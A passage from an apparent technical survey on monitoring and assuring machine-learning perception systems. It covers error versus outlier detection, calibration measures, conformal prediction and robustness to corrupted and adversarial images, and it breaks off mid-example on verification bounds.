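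*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The second looks for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image, and the third for unusual values inside the network. The checks cover different problems, since the camera can produce a blurred image even when the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set met those limits, so the researchers removed the rest before training.

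### Detecting errors instead of outliers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose to drop the first target and test supervisors directly on the second. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = correct answer for x }

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect supervisor would reject exactly those inputs. Each network has its own scope, so retraining a network changes which inputs its supervisor should reject.

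This definition avoids having to decide whether an input comes from "another source". When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become outliers, but the network's label for each image is either right or wrong.

They then asked how many errors a perfect outlier detector would catch. They simulated one by using the true labels of "familiar" and "outlier" in 54 scenarios, pairing each of two network designs with 27 sets of outliers. The sets covered unknown classes, altered images and images modified to fool the network. When the outliers were unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because these errors were on familiar images. It missed more with the other kinds of outlier, and also rejected many altered images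 that the network had classified correctly.

The size of the gap depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a network gets 500 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If a tester adds 10,000 images of unknown objects, a perfect outlier detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the tester adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%. On a road where unknown objects are rare, most of a network's errors may therefore be on familiar inputs.

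The choice of target also changed how six real supervisors compared. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training examples, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of outliers. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the network misclassified, the share of errors Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

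Testing out-of-model-scope detection requires the correct answer for every test input, and the results cover only the kinds of error in the test data. Perfect detection is also as hard to achieve as perfect performance on the original task. With two classes, for example, a perfect supervisor could be turned into a perfect classifier by reversing every answer it rejects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently. It defines an input as out of scope if it does not activate the internal features on which the network's prediction relies, which a system could check without knowing the correct answer.

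### Comparing failure detectors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from several research communities for catching a classifier's errors. The comparison used six image datasets and several kinds of change, from new varieties of a familiar class to entirely new classes. None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across all the datasets and kinds of change.

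The table shows their results for a vision transformer when the familiar data is CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures are AURC, the average selective risk, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Artificially corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
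| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis score, designed to detect outliers, was better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across the study, methods designed for outliers did best mainly when the new classes were very different from the familiar ones. A developer who chose a supervisor for its outlier detection could therefore miss more of the errors caused by a new camera or bad weather.

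Traub and colleagues later showed that AURC gives a lot of weight to a few very confident errors, so small differences between methods may not mean much. The gap on new varieties of familiar classes is too large to dismiss for this reason.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can degrade the softmax baseline. A very confident network produces many softmax values so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, and the supervisor can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating the vision transformer's right answers from its wrong ones fell from 0.949 with 64-bit numbers to 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, although the network was the same each time.

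In a March 2026 study, Li, Sha and colleagues tested whether a second score, designed to detect outliers, could make up for the weaknesses of softmax confidence. They mixed familiar images with outliers and counted both misclassified images and accepted outliers as errors. The table gives the average selective risk with softmax alone and with the most helpful second score.

| Familiar data and outliers | Softmax alone | With a second score |
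|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar outliers | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, very different outliers | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, similar outliers | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, very different outliers | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The second score helped most with very different outliers. Even these gains are optimistic estimates, because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each level of coverage.

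On CIFAR-100, changing how the network was trained reduced the risk from similar outliers more than adding a second score did, and reduced the risk from very different outliers about as much. With the researchers' own training recipe and softmax alone, the risk fell to 17.3% for similar outliers and 31.4% for very different ones. Some of this improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. But higher accuracy did not guarantee lower risk, since training with CutMix raised accuracy by half a percentage point and increased the two risks to 25.8% and 42.7%.

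### Supervising street scenes pixel by pixel

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. Segmenting street scenes is much harder than classifying small photographs. They tested three networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mainly in German cities. The test images came from Cityscapes and three other driving datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, Audi's A2D2 from southern Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel.

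Their supervisor computes the Mahalanobis distance between the network's outputs for each pixel and its outputs for correctly classified training pixels of the predicted class. The system discards pixels whose distance is too large. They measured the network's performance by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Risk is 1 minus IoU.

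The example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels covered. Each cell below gives the IoU without the supervisor, then the coverage at which the risk fell to 15%.

| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 82.5% / 99.2% | 80.1% / 98.2% | 81.0% / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 72.8% / 86.2% | 70.9% / 46.4% | 74.7% / 93.5% |
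| A2D2 | 59.4% / 0.3% | 52.8% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9% / 0.1% | 47.6% / 0.1% | 57.5% / 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1% / 0.2% | 42.0% / 0.0% | 57.3% / 0.1% |

On KITTI-360, the supervisor cut the best network's risk from about 25% to 15% by discarding fewer than 7% of the pixels. On A2D2 and BDD100K, no network met the requirement, and for most of them the supervisor had to discard nearly all the pixels to reach 15%. When it kept half the pixels on BDD100K, the best network's risk was still 28.6%. PSPNet was the best of the three on Cityscapes, but the larger DeepLab network did better on all the other datasets.

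The supervisor also became less reliable as the networks did. Its AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones was 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, but between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. In several of PSPNet's tests, a stricter threshold even raised the risk, which means the supervisor was discarding correctly classified pixels and keeping misclassified ones.

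Unfamiliar streets explain only part of this. Some BDD100K cameras point in a different direction, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, so a network can be marked wrong for following the Cityscapes labels. However, Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car could not do, so their results are a best case for the supervisor.

Pixel coverage is also a poor guide to safety. A distant pedestrian occupies a tiny part of an image, so a system could accept its predictions for 99% of the pixels and still reject those for every pedestrian. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger, and that the car should then proceed with caution.

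### From errors to harm

To measure the third target, testers have to include the rest of the system. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores for this. Let S be the average safety of a system over a set of scenarios, and M how well it carries out its task:

safety gain = S(network with supervisor) − S(network alone)

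residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(network with supervisor)

availability cost = M(network alone) − M(network with supervisor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard from the network's errors. Developers have to define S and M themselves, so they must state which errors matter. For example, misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

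They tested the scores in a driving simulator. In 53 simulations, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. Most of these simulations had a fault in the camera image, such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. The supervisor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly. The researchers first counted errors in individual images, then looked at what happened to the car.

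| What S and M measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The supervisor caught about three quarters of the errors on individual images and rarely rejected a correct output, but in simulated driving it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80%. Much of the lost availability was due to the simulation's rules. The car stopped for good at the first alarm, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated all the remaining driving time. A car that slowed down and then continued would lose less. The simulated car could also stop instantly, so the supervisor probably prevented more accidents than it would on a road.

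The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that replay the same scenarios with and without the supervisor, so that testers can see which interventions prevented dangerous behaviour and which were unnecessary.

False alarms can also reduce safety. Guérin and colleagues tested a supervisor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The network proposes landing zones and the supervisor rejects those it considers unsafe. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The supervisor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would come down, because it sometimes rejected the only good place to land.

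## When can a network's stated confidence be trusted?

A supervisor that uses softmax confidence as its anomaly score only needs the confidence to be lower on bad inputs than on good ones. Other parts of a system may need the confidence value to be accurate. A car's planner might weigh a 3% chance of a pedestrian against the downsides of braking, which makes sense only if pedestrians turn up in about 3% of such cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that relies more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead.

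### Measuring calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always matches how often it is right:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, for example, 80 should be correct. No finite test set can check this exactly, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Testers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_m in each bin m:

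ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier with two classes makes 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 52% | 3 points | 0.15 points |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.50 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 76% | 10 points | 2.00 points |
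| 90–100% | 600 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 3.00 points |

The ECE is 5.9%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the network is overconfident. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 10% here.

When confidence is high, a modest gap between confidence and accuracy can mean many more errors than expected. In the top bin, an average confidence of 98% implies 12 errors in 600 predictions, but the network makes 42. An engineer who relied on the stated confidence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of 3.5.

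The result also depends on how wide the bins are. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that binning can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. But narrow bins hold few predictions, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated network at 90% confidence, the average chance gap is about 7 percentage points with 10 predictions in a bin and less than 1 point with 1,000. The chance gap tends to be larger for less accurate networks. For one family of networks, more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

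There is no agreed pass mark either. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the acceptable ECE depends on how much risk a use can tolerate. It treats an ECE below 10% as acceptable for less critical tasks, a threshold that the overconfident network in the table would meet.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose one image in ten contains a pedestrian. A program that ignores the image and always outputs "no pedestrian" at 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0, even though it misses every pedestrian. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE allows such trivial solutions because it is not a proper scoring rule.

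A proper score is best, on average, when the predictor outputs the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. With two classes, it is the average of

(1 − probability given to the correct class)²

If the true probability of a pedestrian is q and the network outputs p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so a network can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. The next table compares the useless program with a network that uses the images.

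| | Useless program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pedestrian | 10% for all 100 images | 80% for 10 images, 2.2% for 90 |
| Images with a pedestrian | 10 of 100 | 8 of the 10, and 2 of the 90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.036 |

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, so it is 0.090 for both predictors. Reliability measures miscalibration and is 0 for both. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. It is 0 for the program and 0.054 for the network, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

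Cross-entropy loss is also a proper score, but it can penalise errors on rare events far more heavily. If a hazard occurs in 0.1% of cases and a network gives it a probability of 0 instead of 0.1%, the network's expected Brier score worsens by only one millionth, but its cross-entropy loss becomes infinite the first time the hazard occurs. According to Ovadia and colleagues, the Brier score can give rare events too little weight, and cross-entropy can give them too much.

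### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger, more accurate networks of 2017. They also tested a simple correction, temperature scaling.

| Data | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
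| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles | Text classifier, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" measures expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. ECE rose with more layers, wider layers or less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper's explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can lower the loss only by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss got worse. Choosing a network by its accuracy can therefore result in worse probabilities.

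Temperature scaling uses a temperature T, as ODIN does, but to correct the confidence instead of detecting outliers:

1. Developers train the network as usual and then freeze its weights.
2. They run it on validation data and record the raw scores.
3. They find the single value of T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those data.
4. In use, the system divides every raw score by T before applying softmax.

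For example, raw scores of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98.2%, and dividing both scores by T = 2 lowers it to 88.1%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A more flexible method, which mixes the scores of all the classes, overfitted the validation data and raised the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%.

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T, chosen to make confidence correct on average for data like the validation data. It is less useful for a supervisor that rejects low-confidence inputs. With two classes, the scaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a supervisor with a suitably adjusted threshold will catch exactly the same errors as before.

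The trend Guo and colleagues saw did not continue. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best calibrated included vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, two highly accurate designs without the convolutional filters of earlier image networks. One large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% on ImageNet and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated within most families, but newer families were better calibrated than older ones.

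More pre-training data did not explain the improvement. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 1.85% when pre-trained on 1.3 million images, 1.82% on 12.8 million and 1.85% on 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect network design matters most.

They also asked whether a developer should prefer the better calibrated or the more accurate of two networks, assuming that the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty when confidence was low. In one comparison, the network with an 8-point lower error rate did better than the one with a 0.9-point lower expected calibration error unless the system declined more than 70% of inputs. A different balance of penalties could change this result.

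Some newer networks are underconfident. Minderer and colleagues found this in a family trained with label smoothing, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that changing the loss function alone can cause it. Underconfidence offsets the usual overconfidence on corrupted images, so it can look like an advantage there. But when Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling, networks trained without label smoothing were better calibrated than those trained with it at every level of corruption.

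Comparisons of calibration methods also depend on how well researchers train the baselines. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) report an ECE of 1.0% on CIFAR-10 for their own method and 4.4% to 10.2% for ten established ones, including temperature scaling. But Guo and colleagues had brought all five of their CIFAR-10 networks below 1% with temperature scaling alone, so weak baselines may partly explain VOLTA's large advantage.

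### Ambiguous inputs and missing data

A network's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. A distant blur that could be a person or a post causes aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images won't make that blur clearer. A type of vehicle missing from the training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

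Softmax values can express the first kind of uncertainty, but *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) explains that they leave out uncertainty about the network's weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and an ordinary network uses only one of them. Its confidence about the new vehicle may be very high even if the other settings would give different predictions.

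Suppose five networks with different settings each estimate the probability that an image contains a pedestrian. If all five give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement suggests a lack of relevant training data. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two ways to obtain multiple predictions for the same image.

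Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units inside the network to zero for each example, which helps to prevent overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, propose leaving it on:

1. The system runs the same input through the network many times, with different units set to zero each time.
2. It averages the outputs to get a prediction.
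3. It uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty about the weights.

Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates a form of Bayesian inference, which weights every possible model by how well it fits the data and the prior assumptions. The proof does not guarantee that the resulting confidence is calibrated. In one experiment, they trained networks on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and used them to predict a value far beyond the data. The prediction was badly wrong whether they ran the network once without dropout or many times with it, but the spread of the repeated runs showed that the prediction was very uncertain.

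A deep ensemble, a method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), consists of several complete networks. Developers train each network on the same data from a different random starting point, using a proper score as the loss, and average the networks' softmax values. The method uses the differences between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found in their stress tests. Ensembles have no formal guarantee either, and ten networks need ten times the computing power and storage of one.

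### Calibration on shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on photographs with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They also used data on clicks on online adverts, replacing some of the information about each advert or user with random values. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. For ImageNet, it also gives the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of the shifted versions exceeded.

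| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, 75th percentile | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the images, but less as the corruption got stronger, because the temperature is a fixed number chosen on ordinary data. On the advert data it made calibration worse. Ensembles performed best under corruption on ImageNet, and most of the benefit on images came from the first five networks. Size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption.

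A lower ECE did not always mean better predictions. Dropout more than halved the median ECE on corrupted ImageNet, but its median Brier score was 0.754, slightly worse than the 0.733 of plain softmax. The ensemble improved both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667.

None of the methods was reliable on unknown classes. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

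Ovadia and colleagues conclude that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues are more optimistic, because the model families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also among the best on several shifted datasets. Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same network design, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared designs. A better design can help on both ordinary and shifted data, but a correction fitted to ordinary data may help only on that data. Both studies found that calibration generally gets worse as the shift increases.

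A system could adjust the temperature for each input if a fixed temperature can't adapt to a shift. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small physical car with a network that predicts whether the car will remain safe. The system reduces the network's confidence when an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image poorly. It also averages the network's predictions over the original image and eight altered copies.

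The researchers fitted the adjustment on artificially altered data, then tested the car with four real problems: darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing. Average ECE was 11.6%, compared with 18.4% for the best existing method. The image-based anomaly score accounted for the gains even with steering faults, because bad steering soon leads to unfamiliar images. But an error of 11.6% is large for a number meant to express safety. The method also assumes that real and artificial problems with the same anomaly scores make the network equally unreliable.

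Language models' softmax values are also hard to read as confidence in an answer, because they are probabilities of the next piece of text, and a correct answer can have many wordings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave an ECE of 0.7% on such questions before post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant, and 7.4% afterwards. Post-training can therefore damage calibration, but GPT-4 is too old to show how well current models are calibrated, and multiple-choice results may not apply to long answers.

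### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the network. Instead of one class with a confidence, it outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version:

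1. Developers set aside n labelled examples that the network never saw in training, called the calibration data.
2. For each one, they compute a score, such as 1 minus the softmax value of the correct class. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
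4. For a new input, the system outputs every class whose softmax value is at least 1 − q.

With 500 examples and α = 10%, q is the 451st score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15. An image with values of 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.25 for "cyclist" and 0.15 split between two other classes gives the set "pedestrian or cyclist".

The method works because the new example's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 501 scores. The chance that it is one of the lowest 451 is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%. In general,

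P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

If there are no ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Researchers call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs that a supervisor accepts, also called coverage.

The argument requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition. The network does not have to be accurate. If its scores are random noise, the sets still contain the correct class often enough, but only because they include a large random selection of classes. A set such as "pedestrian or no pedestrian" always contains the correct class but gives the car no information about whether a pedestrian is present.

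### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. For any one set of 500 calibration examples, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about a percentage point.

The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of input separately. Suppose 90% of the calibration images are clear and 10% are foggy. The sets could contain the correct class for 95% of clear images but only 45% of foggy ones, and the average would still be 90%. If half the images in use were foggy, the rate would fall to 70%. The guarantee would not apply in that case, because the new images would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration data.

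The guarantee does not apply to an object from an unknown class, since no set of known classes can contain the right answer. The predicted set may still be small, and people could easily mistake that for certainty.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a lot of data. An α of 1 in 10,000, the failure rate that Knight reports for the shutdown software at Sizewell B, requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including every class in every prediction set. Even with enough examples, the guarantee does not distinguish errors that endanger people from those that don't.

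### Relaxing the limits

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual input. Without assumptions about the data, however, no method can achieve this when inputs vary continuously, unless it often gives uselessly large sets. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

Adaptive prediction sets use a different score, with the system adding classes from the most to the least likely until their total softmax value reaches a threshold that developers set from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler method gives the smallest sets on average but tends to include the correct class too rarely for hard groups of inputs and more often than necessary for easy ones. Adaptive sets aim to reduce this imbalance, but their guarantee still holds only on average.

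Group-balanced conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each group, such as clear and foggy images. This guarantees 90% coverage within each group, so the guarantee still holds if the proportion of foggy images changes. But developers must choose the groups in advance and have enough calibration data for each, and the system must recognise which group a new image belongs to. A related method sets a separate threshold for each class, so that easy classes can't make up for failures on pedestrians.

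Other extensions deal with shifts directly. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the same input would still have the same label, developers can give more weight to calibration examples of kinds that are more common in use than in the calibration data. For example, if fog rises from 10% to 50% of images, each foggy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The guarantee then holds again if the weights are right. If the data change gradually, developers can give more weight to recent examples, but the guarantee weakens depending on how far the data have drifted, which developers rarely know. Neither kind of weighting helps with snow if the calibration data contain no snow.

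## How is robustness to altered inputs measured, and what can be proved about it?

Conformal prediction limits the error rate over many inputs, provided they come from the same source as the calibration data. Robustness concerns whether a network that classifies an individual input correctly will still do so when that input is altered, for example when fog covers the scene, the pixel values change slightly, or the camera moves.

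| Kind of change | Examples | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | Fog, sensor noise, motion blur | Average accuracy over several types and strengths |
| Worst-case small perturbation | A barely visible change to the pixels, chosen to cause an error | Accuracy under attack, or the smallest change that alters the answer |
| Physical change of scene | A moved camera, a turned object, a partly covered sign | Accuracy over a range of positions, angles or coverings |

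### Natural corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over a set of corruptions:

corruption robustness = average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here f is the network, x an image, y its correct label and c a corruption such as fog. Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Some types are harder than others, so they divide a network's error rates E(s) at each strength s by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline:

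corruption error = Σ_s E(s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s)

A network can do well on this absolute measure just by being good at classifying images in general. The relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative corruption error = Σ_s (E(s) − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet,clean)

The two measures can rank networks differently, as in this invented example with one strength of fog:

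| | Baseline | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clear images | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Error in fog | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 105% | 75% |

Network A is the better choice for a foggy road, but fog adds far more errors to A than to B. Similarly, from AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative measure barely changed. The newer network did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. A safety engineer also needs the plain error rate for each condition, because neither measure is an error rate.

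*DINOv3* (2025) presents an image model that is much newer than ResNet-50 and was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models in the paper's comparison.

For video, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often the predicted class changes between consecutive frames that differ only slightly. This flip probability needs no labels, but a network that predicts the same wrong class for every frame gets a perfect score.

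Simulated weather is also only an approximation. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a filter over a flat photograph can't reproduce. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a later benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, that uses the scene's three-dimensional shape to make such effects more realistic.

### Worst-case perturbations

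Corruption benchmarks measure average performance, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case among all small changes to an image. Researchers usually let each colour value change by at most ε. For example, ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every such change.

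Testers cannot try every altered version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 values, there are about 10^3,780 possible images. Testers instead run an attack, which is a search for a change that causes an error. The share of images for which the attack finds no such change is called accuracy under attack. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a change that causes an error.

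*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs. Both searches used the same 1,000 images and ε = 4/255. AutoAttack combines four attack methods.

| Network | No attack | Single search method | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
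| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The better test lowered ResNet-101's score by 4.3 points without any change to the network, and an even better test might lower it further. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly. Some of those defences had only made the gradient useless for guiding the search, so searches that didn't depend on that gradient still found harmful changes.

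Standard tests have made results easier to compare. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255. Without an attack, it classified 93.6% correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

Measuring the smallest change that alters the network's answer gives more detail than testing at a single ε. If a search finds an error at 5/255 and a proof rules out errors up to 2/255, the smallest such change is larger than 2/255 and no larger than 5/255.

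Poor adversarial robustness doesn't necessarily mean frequent failures on the road, because the pixel changes caused by fog and dirt aren't chosen to be the worst possible. Adversarial robustness matters most where someone might tamper with the input, or where engineers want a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often each change occurs.

### How a proof works

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every allowed change. A typical property to prove is that, for every image within ε of a given photograph, the correct class has a higher raw score than any other. A verifier computes bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

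Most of the units in many networks are ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z and outputs a = max(0, z). Take one with z = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.9 in the original image, and let each vary by 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.8 and 1.0.
- z is therefore at least 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4.
- The output a lies between 0 and 0.4.

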